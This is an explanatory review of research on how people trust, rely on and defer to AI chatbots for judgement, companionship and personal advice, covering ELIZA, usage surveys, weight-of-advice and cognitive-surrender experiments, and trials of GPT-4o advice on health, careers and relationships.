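# Deference to AI Judgement and Trust in AI for Companionship and Personal Advice

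## What it means to rely on an AI's judgement or company

People rely on an AI's judgement when they let its answers guide what they think or do, and on its company when they seek from it the kind of attention they usually seek from each other. Both habits go back to the first chatbot, ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1964 and 1966.

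ELIZA replied by rearranging the user's own words. As Weizenbaum explained in *ELIZA* (1966), the program scanned each typed sentence for keywords, split the sentence around the most important one and fitted the pieces into a stock phrase. It could answer "I am very unhappy these days" with "How long have you been very unhappy these days?", and the same rule worked on any words after "I am". If a sentence had no keyword, the program replied with a filler such as "Please go on", or sometimes with a reworked piece of something the user had typed earlier.

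ELIZA's main script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns a patient's words back into questions. Weizenbaum picked this role because it demands little knowledge. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, and credited the program with background knowledge and insight that they had supplied themselves.

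Many of the students and colleagues who tried ELIZA typed in problems from their lives and relationships. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, their sense of intimacy persisted after Weizenbaum explained how the program worked. The most famous user is his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. In *Weizenbaum's secretary*, Berry and Ciston (2024) traced the story through his writings of 1967 and 1976. They had wondered whether the women in his accounts were composites of several users, but later became confident that they knew the secretary's name.

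The anecdote is fairly weak evidence that she thought the program understood her, since someone who sends her boss out of the room probably just wants to type something private. But she knew it was a machine, and that did not put her off. Weizenbaum worried that if such a simple program could create an illusion of understanding, it could perhaps also create an illusion of judgement worth believing.

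Today's chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to produce language from huge amounts of text. ELIZA discarded nearly everything its users typed, while many current systems keep personal details from one conversation to the next. They are also available at any hour, including, as Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, late at night and just after an argument, when friends may be asleep or busy. The biggest change is that LLMs give fluent and often good answers on almost any subject, whereas ELIZA's users had to supply all the insight themselves. Relying on an LLM can therefore be sensible, but it is hard to know when.

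### Trust, reliance and deference

Suppose a woman quarrels with her sister and asks a chatbot whether she should apologise, and it recommends that she does. Her *trust* is her belief that the chatbot is competent and well-meaning, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Her *reliance* is what she does with the advice, such as whether she phones her sister to apologise.

*Deference* is narrower than reliance. A woman defers to a chatbot if she phones her sister to apologise because it recommended doing so, without weighing the reasons herself. If she reads its reply, realises that she did mock her sister's new job, and apologises for that, she has relied on the chatbot without deferring to it. The phone call would sound the same in both cases, which is why deference is harder to study than reliance.

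She may also trust the advice but be too proud to act on it, and let the week go by. Or she may act on advice she doesn't trust. She suspects that chatbots recommend apologies to everybody, but she phones anyway because the family dinner is tonight and she has nobody else to ask.

A poll from Elon University in the United States shows a little of this gap. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) covers adults who use LLMs for social, emotional or personal purposes. In May 2026, 53% of them agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, while only 46% had "complete" or "a lot" of trust in the information and advice they got. By subtraction, at least 7% ask without trusting much. (Asking is still a step short of acting.)

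*Overreliance* is accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting it when it is right. Researchers can measure either one only when they know the right answer, which they do for a quiz question but rarely for advice about a quarrel between sisters. They can still ask people about their own reliance. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) found that 39% of American LLM users thought they were growing too dependent on LLMs for answers rather than thinking for themselves.

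### Companion chatbots and general-purpose assistants

Companies sell *companion chatbots*, such as Replika and Character.AI, for social or emotional use. *General-purpose assistants*, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, handle many tasks, from writing code to planning a holiday. The type of product doesn't determine how a given person uses it. Many people confide in assistants, and Shi and colleagues argue that this often begins by accident, during another task.

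In the Elon poll, 83% of respondents had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% had used Character.AI. The sample was 1,000 people from online panels, and the pollsters began by asking about use of LLMs "such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot" (Rainie and Husser, 2026, *The Rise of AI Companions*). The poll probably undercounts users of companion products, because someone who talks only to a Replika partner might well have answered no to that question.

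### How many people do this

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults, a sample that matched the census, before a month-long trial of conversations with AI. A third (33%) had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Far more people used general-purpose AI (68%) than AI made for companionship (5%). Younger people and heavy users of AI were more likely to have sought such contact. Everyone in the sample had joined a study that involved talking to an AI, so people who dislike the idea may be missing from it.

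American figures are lower. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that, as of February 2026, 10% of all US adults ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Guskin and Schreier (2026), in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, reported Pew's finding that 49% of adults had ever used a chatbot. So roughly one in five people who have used chatbots use them for emotional support or advice.

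Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that adults under 30 are twice as likely as adults nationally to say they get emotional support from chatbots. Yet when Pew Research Center (2026) polled 3,488 adults in June 2026, younger adults mostly doubted that chatbots help people who turn to them for company or mental health support. The doubters and the users may be different people, but use is spreading in an age group with low expectations of it.

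Most of the apparent disagreement between the Elon poll and Pew comes from Elon's broad definition of "AI companion users". Elon puts 27% of adult internet users in this group, but it includes anyone who had used an LLM for amusement in the previous six months, as 66% of the group had. Only 38% of the group had asked for advice on personal matters, and 20% had turned to AI when lonely. Those shares amount to about 10% and 5% of adult internet users, close to Pew's 10% and 4%. The match is partly luck, because the two polls differ in their questions and time frames.

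Survey results can depend on question wording, even within one organisation. In February 2026, 20% of US adults told Pew that they ever use chatbots to get medical advice. In June, Pew asked about eight specific uses, including making sense of lab results and getting information that people are uncomfortable talking about. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) found that 34% of adults used chatbots in at least one of these ways. Some of the increase may be real growth over four months, but a list of concrete examples also helps people remember what they have done.

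Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* describes a George Mason University survey of 507 adults in December 2025, in which 53.6% used chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. That figure looks too high to accept, because it is more than the share of adults who, by Pew's count, had ever used a chatbot for anything. Pollsters disagree about overall use, and Rainie and Anderson found that 65% of US adults in May 2026 had used an LLM in the past week. Even on that count, about four in five users would have to be managing their mental health with a chatbot for the 53.6% figure to be right.

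Surveys of young people follow the same pattern, with modest figures for narrow questions and large ones for broad questions.

- Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) covers Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. In that survey, 12% had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation.
- Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites a Rithm Project survey in which 18% of American teenagers used AI for "personal and relational support".
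- Nearly one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 used chatbots for mental health advice, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), a summary of a survey of 1,009 people in November 2025.
- Four in five American teenagers use chatbots "for schoolwork and emotional support", Chatterjee (2026), in *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support*, reported in October 2026. Homework surely accounts for much of that.

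The newest and largest survey is by Gallup, which questioned more than 16,000 young people around the world. Of them, 33% said they had an AI companion, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), which quotes a report by the news site 404 Media. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. At least 26% must therefore have had both, which is most of those with an AI companion. Gallup ran the survey online, so it left out young people without internet access.

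Companies can measure how people use AI by looking at the conversations themselves. Shi and colleagues cite reports on ChatGPT and Claude in which emotional support made up about 3% of all interactions. They compare this with a nationally representative US survey in which about 25% of users had turned to AI for emotional support.

Both figures can be right. Suppose 100 users each have 100 conversations in a year, and 25 of them bring a personal trouble to the chatbot 12 times each. Then 25% of users have confided in it, but those 300 conversations are only 3% of the 10,000 total. A survey counts a person who confided once the same as a person who confides every night. A count of conversations gives most weight to whatever heavy users do most, which may be coding or office work. It can also miss confidences made during other tasks, since a request for help with a tense email that includes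 a complaint about a colleague may be counted as writing. A company's logs also cover only its own product, so the 3% leaves out companion apps, where the share is probably far higher.

The surveys are the better guide to how many people rely on an AI's judgement or company, while the conversation counts better measure how much of an assistant's work this makes up. A small share can still be a large number of exchanges, since 3% of a billion is 30 million.

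### How to read the evidence

Prevalence figures measure how many people use AI in these ways, not how it affects them. The strongest design for studying the effects is usually a *randomised trial*, in which researchers randomly assign people to different conditions, such as a warm or a formal chatbot. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if they later differ by more than chance would explain, the chatbot is the likely cause. A *long-term observational study* follows people who choose for themselves how much to use AI. It captures ordinary life and can run for years, but it makes cause and effect hard to separate. If heavy users end up lonelier, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have turned to the chatbot.

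Much of the evidence is *self-report*, in which people rate their own trust, loneliness or attachment. These ratings are often the only way to learn how someone feels, but they are a poor substitute for *observed behaviour*, such as whether a person changed an answer or came back the next day. Shi and colleagues note that their own main evidence, participants' stated preferences for discussing personal issues with a human or an AI, may not match what people go on to do.

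Kirk and colleagues *preregistered* their trial, which means they recorded their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to measure twenty outcomes and report only the two that came out well, and it makes a finding of no effect more believable.

Researchers often give the size of an effect in *standard deviations*, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations moves a person from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile, and an effect of 0.5 to about the 69th. By convention, the first is called small and the second medium. Other studies report points on a scale from 0 to 100. A five-point shift is large if nearly everyone scores between 45 and 55, but small if scores run from 10 to 90.

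## How much weight people give an AI's answer, and when they stop checking it

Psychologists measure how far advice moves people with the *judge-adviser experiment*. A participant, the judge, first estimates some number, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph. The experimenter then shows the judge an adviser's estimate and asks for a final answer, often with a bonus for accuracy. The judge has already committed to a number, so the experimenter can see how far the advice shifted it. The score is the *weight of advice*:

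weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A man guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, sees an AI's estimate of 140, and changes his answer to 120. His weight of advice is 0.5, because he moved half the distance from his first guess to the AI's estimate. He would score 0 if he ignored the advice and 1 if he adopted it. Researchers usually count scores below 0 as 0 and scores above 1 as 1, which hides anyone who moves away from an adviser out of dislike. The score is undefined when the advice matches the first guess.

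*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people typically move their estimates only 30 to 35% of the way towards advice, and lose accuracy as a result. Whether that is too little in a given case depends on how good the adviser is.

### The best weight

Assume that neither the man nor the AI tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are independent, so his being wrong in one direction tells us nothing about the AI. Let *P* be the standard deviation of the person's errors and *A* that of the AI's. The square of each is its *variance*. If he puts weight *w* on the AI's estimate and 1 − *w* on his own, the variance of his final error is (1 − *w*)²*P*² + *w*²*A*². This is smallest when

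best weight = *P*² / (*P*² + *A*²)

If his errors have a standard deviation of 20 sweets and the AI's have one of 10, the best weight to give the AI's answer is 400 / (400 + 100), or 0.8. That brings the standard deviation of his final error down to about 8.9, compared with 10 if he copies the AI, 11.2 if he moves halfway to its answer, and 13.7 if he moves a third of the way. Splitting the difference therefore does worse here than copying, even though it feels fair and open-minded. His own guess is still useful, because any weight on the AI's answer between 0.6 and 1 gives a smaller typical error than copying.

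*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) uses the same rule to model people who combine an expert's recommendation with an AI assistant's. In the model, people weight each source by how accurate they *believe* it is. If the man wrongly believes that his errors are smaller than the AI's, 10 against 20, he gives the AI a weight of 0.2 when the correct weight is 0.8.

They also ran an online forecasting game with 69 participants. Those who saw recommendations from two AI sources gave their own first judgement roughly a third of the weight, which would be about right if all three were equally accurate and independent. When getting advice from the personal AI took an extra step, some participants never sought it and others tried but failed to get it. Reliance therefore depends on how often people ask for advice as well as how much they change their judgement after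 seeing it.

In the model, a financial adviser who expects clients to consult a chatbot that recommends too much risk has a reason to recommend too little. Clients who don't consult it then get bad advice.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail with LLMs, which learn from text that people wrote. The man and the AI may both have picked up the same false claim. If *C* is the covariance of their errors, a measure of how far they go wrong together, the best weight becomes

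best weight = (*P*² − *C*) / (*P*² + *A*² − 2*C*)

With the same standard deviations of 20 and 10 and a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, *C* is 100 and the best weight on the AI's estimate is 1, so his guess adds nothing. At higher correlations, the best estimate lies beyond the AI's, on the side away from his guess, because he tends to miss in the same direction as the AI but by more.

When two equally accurate estimates have correlated errors, the best weight on each is still 0.5, but averaging reduces the error less. Two guesses with errors of 20 average out to an error of 14.1 if they are independent, and to 17.3 if the correlation is 0.5. Shared errors are a poor reason to prefer one's own guess to a more accurate AI's, but they do make it less reassuring when the AI agrees, or when a second chatbot with similar training agrees with the first.

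### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

For decades researchers worried that people relied on machines too little. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies in 1954 and found that simple statistical formulas beat human experts. A later review of 136 studies put the formulas' average advantage at 10%, yet professionals kept preferring their own judgement.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) offered an explanation. In the first of its five studies, 361 people played business school admissions officers and predicted how well real past applicants had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and saw the true result after each. Others made their own predictions, did both, or skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus for the next ten applicants would depend on the model's predictions or their own, with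 a dollar for each close prediction.

People who had watched the model make forecasts were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat them. The model made mistakes, as any forecaster does, and people lost confidence in it faster than in a human who made the same mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this to a driver who forgives their own bad choice of route but stops trusting the GPS after it makes the same one.

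Logg and colleagues later found what looked like the opposite, which they named *algorithm appreciation*. They gave everyone identical advice and changed only the label. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. The weight of advice was 0.45 when the estimate was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to other people. Participants also gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's when they forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the last result, the researchers on average expected people to favour the human advice.

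The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it err, whereas Logg and colleagues' participants never saw how the algorithm performed. People in the earlier paper who had seen no performance results either preferred the algorithm or were indifferent. The alternative to the algorithm also matters. Logg and colleagues let people stake their bonus on an algorithm or on a human estimate. The algorithm was chosen by 88% when the estimate was another participant's and 66% when it was their own, so some apparent distrust of algorithms is confidence in one's own judgement.

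People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still give it too little weight. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that an algorithm's estimate drew on 314 people's guesses. If those guesses were independent and unbiased, their average would have 1/314 of one person's error variance, and the best weight to give it would be 314/315, or nearly 1. Participants gave the estimate a weight of 0.34. Seventy national security professionals discounted all advice so heavily that, when it came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary online participants.

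Two large reviews have since tried to work out when each reaction appears. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes an analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues of 163 studies, with more than 82,000 reactions. People preferred AI only where it seemed more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment. They tended to favour AI for detecting fraud and humans for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on the ratings of outside coders who, according to MIT Sloan, judged how capable AI seemed in each setting and how much personal treatment the task needed.

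Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 participants over two decades of consumer research. They found a slight average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations, and argue that resistance to AI depends on context, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it. The average combines reactions to crude recommendation software with reactions to ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to anyone's attitude today.

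People can also prefer an adviser without relying on it more. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, an experiment published in November 2026, compares people who discussed a real donation with an LLM, people who discussed it with a human, and people who got no advice. Participants rated the LLM's advice more highly than the human advice, yet final donations did not differ across the three groups. Perhaps people already know how generous they want to be. They have less of a view of their own when an AI answers a puzzle they can't solve.

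### Automation bias and cognitive surrender

In the 1990s, psychologists who studied aircraft cockpits described *automation bias*, the tendency to let the output of an automated aid that usually works replace one's own watching and checking. A pilot commits an *error of omission* if she misses a fuel leak because no alarm sounded. She commits an *error of commission* if she shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning, although her other instruments look normal. A radiologist may likewise overlook a tumour that software failed to mark, or order a biopsy of healthy tissue that it marked.

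Doctors who repeatedly defer to AI during endoscopy can also get worse at diagnosis without it, according to evidence cited in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026).

Shaw and Nave argue that chatbots allow something broader than automation bias. They call using a calculator *cognitive offloading*, because the person still decides which sum to do. In *cognitive surrender*, the person stops deliberating and adopts the AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. They looked for cognitive surrender in three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, where a trial is one person's attempt at one question.

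Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, five machines make five widgets in five minutes, and people have to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The answer is five minutes, but many people say 100.

In Study 1, 121 people worked alone and 238 had a chat window with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the correct answer on randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong one on the others, always with a short, confident explanation.

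People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with an AI assistant got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give faulty ones. They consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its faulty ones, so they noticed some of the mistakes.

Access to the assistant also raised people's average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall reliably among people who happened to get more faulty answers.

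#### Time pressure, money and feedback

In Shaw and Nave's Study 2 (485 people), some participants had only 30 seconds per question, and running out of time counted as a wrong answer. The time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% among people answering without the assistant. Under the same limit, people who consulted the assistant at least twice got 71.3% right when it was correct, but only 12.1% when it was faulty. The limit did not reliably change how well people told good advice from bad. It mostly left them less able to work out answers themselves.

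In Shaw and Nave's Study 3 (450 people), half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the faulty AI answers they saw, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the correct ones, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. These participants became more selective, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues found that people may abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. Because Shaw and Nave combined the money with the feedback, it is impossible to tell which caused the difference.

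Even then, people followed more than half of the faulty answers. Their confidence was about equally high whether the assistant was right or wrong, though more confident answers were somewhat more likely to be correct.

#### Who surrendered most

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of following faulty answers. In Study 1, a rise of one standard deviation in trust multiplied the odds of following one by about 3.5. People who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test followed fewer faulty answers in Study 1, but not in Study 2. People who enjoy effortful thinking were more accurate when the assistant was faulty, and consulted it less. *Who Listens to AI?* (Shu, Jia and He, 2026) suggests that people with high attachment anxiety, who tend to fear rejection, may adopt mistaken suggestions from AI.

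#### How much of this was surrender

Shaw and Nave pooled three experiments and found that people gave a faulty assistant's wrong answer in 73.2% of the trials in which they consulted it. They classed these trials as cognitive surrender. That share is probably too high, because it also counts people who had already thought of the same wrong answer before asking. The assistant's wrong answers were the tempting ones that people come up with unaided, and people working alone in Study 1 got 54.2% of the questions wrong.

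In Study 1, participants consulted the assistant on 52.8% of the faulty trials and followed it on 79.8% of those, so they gave its wrong answer on about 42 trials in every 100. But they made only about 14 more errors per 100 trials than people working alone. As a rough estimate, only about one in three of the wrong answers they followed replaced a right one, on balance.

A follow rate also can't distinguish someone who copies a correct answer from someone who reads the explanation, sees the trick and agrees. The experiments clearly show that a faulty assistant lowers accuracy, but they give weaker evidence of what people were thinking.

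### When surrender pays

Shaw and Nave concede that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational", since deferring to a statistically better system may be the best policy. Their own data can test this. Let *p* be the share of questions on which the assistant is right. People with access to it break even with people working alone when

71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*) = 45.8

which gives *p* = 36.2%. (Rounding the three figures to 71, 31 and 46 first gives 37.5%.) On these trick questions, an assistant that was wrong more often than not would still have raised average accuracy. The one in the experiment was right about half the time, and it did raise accuracy:

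| Condition | Correct without the assistant | Correct with the assistant available |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | about 51% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 38.9% |
| Study 3, no money or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| Study 3, money and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% |

The figures for answering without the assistant in Studies 2 and 3 come from one question per person, so each could easily be off by six points. Still, in a paper best known for its warning, a chatbot rigged to fail half the time helped people on average, except when they had good reason to think hard for themselves.

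That exception arises because an assistant has to be better to help people who do better alone. In Study 3, the break-even point was about 31% for people without money or feedback and about 53% for people with them.

However, 36.2% is the break-even point for having access to an assistant, and the break-even point for surrendering to it is higher. Someone who copies every answer gets exactly the assistant's accuracy, so this helps only if the assistant is right more than 45.8% of the time. Participants could break even with a less accurate assistant because they consulted it selectively and rejected some of its mistakes. The gap between 36% and 46% roughly measures how much their remaining scrutiny helped.

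The concession therefore holds, and more widely than Shaw and Nave suggest. But it describes what works out well on average, and participants had to decide whether to follow the assistant without knowing how often it was wrong. In Studies 1 and 2 they got no feedback, and anyone who had used ChatGPT had good reason to expect it to solve a short puzzle. Following it was sensible, even though the experiment was set up to make some of its answers wrong. Participants' deference in Study 3 is harder to excuse, because they could see the errors accumulate and still followed most of the faulty answers.

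### Giving up "I don't know"

Leaving a hard question blank is sometimes the best response. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people to see whether AI changes their decision to do so. They asked about tiny visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and chose an LLM that answered almost all of the questions wrong.

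In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the shares were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments without money at stake, people with AI were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Some people with AI must have given up right answers that they knew or could have guessed, so the wrong answers didn't only fill gaps in their knowledge. In the one experiment that measured confidence without money at stake, average confidence was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without it.

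Having money at stake made people slightly more willing to answer "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for a right answer, deducted 10 cents for a wrong one and did neither if they declined to answer. In the experiment that reminded people of these stakes before every question, the share of "I don't know" answers rose from 2% to 8% with AI and from 32% to 41% without it. The researchers had predicted that money would have less effect on declining when people had AI, but found no sign of this in any of three experiments. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it often does in search engines, people without money at stake declined only 1% of the questions.

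Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable, but participants didn't know that. With 10 cents to win or lose, answering pays if the answer is more likely than not to be right, and most people would expect an AI to be at least that reliable on a question about a film. Their confidence is more worrying, because 76 out of 100 is a very high rating for an unfamiliar chatbot's answer about the colour of a turtle.

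### What averages hide

Average accuracy counts all errors equally, so ten corrected quiz answers can outweigh one wrong dose of medicine. It also hides that copying an AI's answers can help people who would have solved none of the puzzles alone while hurting those who would have solved them all. When thousands of people ask the same model, they may all make the same mistake, whereas people who reason alone tend to make different mistakes and can correct each other.

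A score for correct answers also doesn't measure what people learn. Shaw and Nave's data would count a student who copies a correct answer as a success, even if that student fails an exam a month later. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that students' use of generative AI was associated with less time spent on maths problems and less lasting knowledge. It reports that calculators and search engines saved time without the same loss, and attributes the difference to cognitive surrender.

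The AI assistants in experiments also differ from the ones people use at home. Shaw and Nave had to instruct GPT-4o to get its puzzles wrong, and current models nearly always get such puzzles right. Most people would go from answering under half of those questions correctly to almost all of them if they copied a current model. Marcoccia and colleagues had to search for questions obscure enough that an LLM would get them wrong, and the newer models they tried (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) often answered all but the hardest correctly. Both experiments show how people respond to wrong answers, but they can't show how often people get wrong answers in everyday use.

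Rarer errors make surrender cheaper, and they also make checking feel pointless. A check is worth making if

chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × cost of the error > cost of the check

If an AI is wrong 2% of the time and a check catches half of its errors, a one-minute check is worthwhile only if a mistake would cause more than 100 minutes of trouble. By that measure, most trivia isn't worth checking, but a drug dose is. It also means that 99 checks in 100 will find nothing, which can teach people to stop checking. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that it is still untested whether people who are used to a mostly correct AI give up answering "I don't know" as readily as those in the film experiments.

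Most experiments on aversion and appreciation involve a single decision, so they reveal little about how such habits form. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* examines this in five preregistered studies of 1,351 people. In the first study, experienced participants leaned towards the option that was better most of the time, even when it was worse on average. People with that preference would tend to choose an adviser that is slightly better on nine questions and disastrous on the tenth.

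## Acting on AI advice about health, work and relationships

Advice about a bad back or a difficult manager is harder to study than a puzzle, which has a right answer that an experimenter can watch a participant give. There is often no clearly right answer to these personal questions, and people may act on the advice only days or weeks after the conversation, so researchers have to find them again and ask what they did.

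In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied 2,302 UK adults, a sample that broadly matched the census. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about that part of their life. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

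In eight of these, GPT-4o discussed the chosen topic and gave advice. The eight versions covered every combination of three settings:

- **Safety.** GPT-4o's hidden instructions either contained minimal safety guidance or drew on good practice in psychological therapy.
- **Actionability.** The instructions asked for either specific, concrete steps or general advice.
- **Personalisation.** GPT-4o either received the participant's demographic details, questionnaire scores and answers about the problem, or received none of them.

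The ninth group, a control group of 256 people, talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of all participants reported whether they had followed its advice.

Health, careers and relationships were realistic topics to study. They account for 65% of the conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives, according to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026).

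### Whether people followed the advice

Of the people who got personal advice, 75.6% said they had followed it. The control group also had advice to follow, because GPT-4o gave about 0.4 pieces of advice per exchange about hobbies, and 59.5% said they had followed it. The difference is 16 percentage points, and the true figure is probably between 10 and 22.

Following AI advice was most common for health (73.0%), then relationships (70.5%) and careers (64.8%). All three rates are below the 75.6% in the main analysis, so the topic analysis probably counts people differently.

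Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that people may misremember what they did or give the answer they think the researchers want. People can also truthfully say they followed a chatbot's advice when they acted on only part of it. For example, a man with a bad back might get six suggestions, such as walking more, changing his chair and seeing a physiotherapist, but only buy a new chair.

The number of suggestions people received could explain the whole gap between the groups. If people have a 20% chance of acting on each suggestion, independently of the others, then 59% of those who get four suggestions will act on at least one, compared with 74% of those who get six. GPT-4o gave advice much more often when people discussed a problem than when they discussed a hobby, so those who discussed a problem may have been no more willing to follow any particular suggestion.

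Some people would also have done the same thing without the chatbot. The man may already have been planning to see a physiotherapist. *Bloom* (2025) shows how misleading a before-and-after comparison can be. It tested an exercise app with and without an LLM coach, and measured activity by questionnaire in MET-minutes, which give more weight to strenuous exercise. People with the coach went from 415 to 750, a rise of 80% that would look like a triumph for the coach if the study had stopped there. But people without it went from 548 to 894, which is a slightly larger rise in absolute terms. (Individual changes varied so widely that a modest benefit from the coach could still be hidden.)

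One result of the UK trial does suggest that the advice influenced what people did. Participants were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, and they were less likely to have already planned to do something they found surprising. However, the researchers did not randomize how surprising the advice was, and a stated intention to follow the advice was a much stronger predictor of whether participants followed it.

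The 75.6% is therefore a fair estimate of how many people say they used something the chatbot suggested, but it is probably much too high for how many did so *because* the chatbot suggested it. The claim that people "readily" follow AI advice also suggests a comparison with other advisers, but nobody in the trial got advice from a human.

### Personalisation

Of the three settings, only personalisation reliably changed how many people followed the advice, raising the share from 73.6% to 77.7%. The amount of advice was about the same either way, so the personalised suggestions may have fitted people's lives better. The effect is small, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 8 percentage points. Luettgau and colleagues suggest the effect could be larger in everyday use, where an assistant may remember hundreds of conversations.

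A trial at Google DeepMind gives some reason to doubt that. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version received a summary of a long survey about the participant, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third received neither.

After the first day, people with either personalised version were *less* willing to take its advice, by about 0.35 to 0.4 standard deviations. These effects look larger than usual because the researchers scaled them by the variation left within each person's answers. Willingness then rose in all three groups. It rose fastest in the survey group, which had mostly caught up by the fifth day.

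Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them before they have built any rapport. That can't explain the result for the version with memory, because that version had no stored memories on the first day. The researchers note in a footnote that its hidden instructions about how to personalise may have changed its replies even without memories.

The two trials also differ in the information the chatbot had and in what the researchers measured. GPT-4o had participants' answers about the problem they were discussing, whereas DeepMind's survey covered their lives more generally. The difference in measurement matters because people can be lukewarm about advice on the day they receive it and still act on it two weeks later. Together, the trials suggest that knowing the details of someone's problem may help a little, but that personalisation in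 itself has no reliable effect.

DeepMind's researchers also tested reliance directly. After the fifth conversation, participants had to think of unusual uses for a household object and could accept suggestions from the AI, some of which were impossible. They believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. Neither kind of personalisation led people to accept more of the impossible suggestions. People who had used the version with memory accepted somewhat more of the plausible ones, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

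### Stakes, severity and who followed

Luettgau and colleagues were most concerned that people seemed to follow risky advice as often as trivial advice. They had GPT-4o grade the most important suggestion in each conversation for how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse, and how long it would take. More than 60% of people who received advice with "high" or "very high" stakes said they had followed it, and the researchers found no reliable link between the stakes of the advice and whether people followed it.

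This is weaker evidence of recklessness than it sounds. The estimate leaned towards people following advice less often at higher stakes, and narrowly missed statistical significance. Most people discussed fairly low-stakes problems, so there were few cases at the top of the scale. The stakes ratings may also not match what people did. If GPT-4o advises a woman to change career and look up some courses, the grader rates the stakes of the career change, but she can report following the advice after only spending an evening on a college website.

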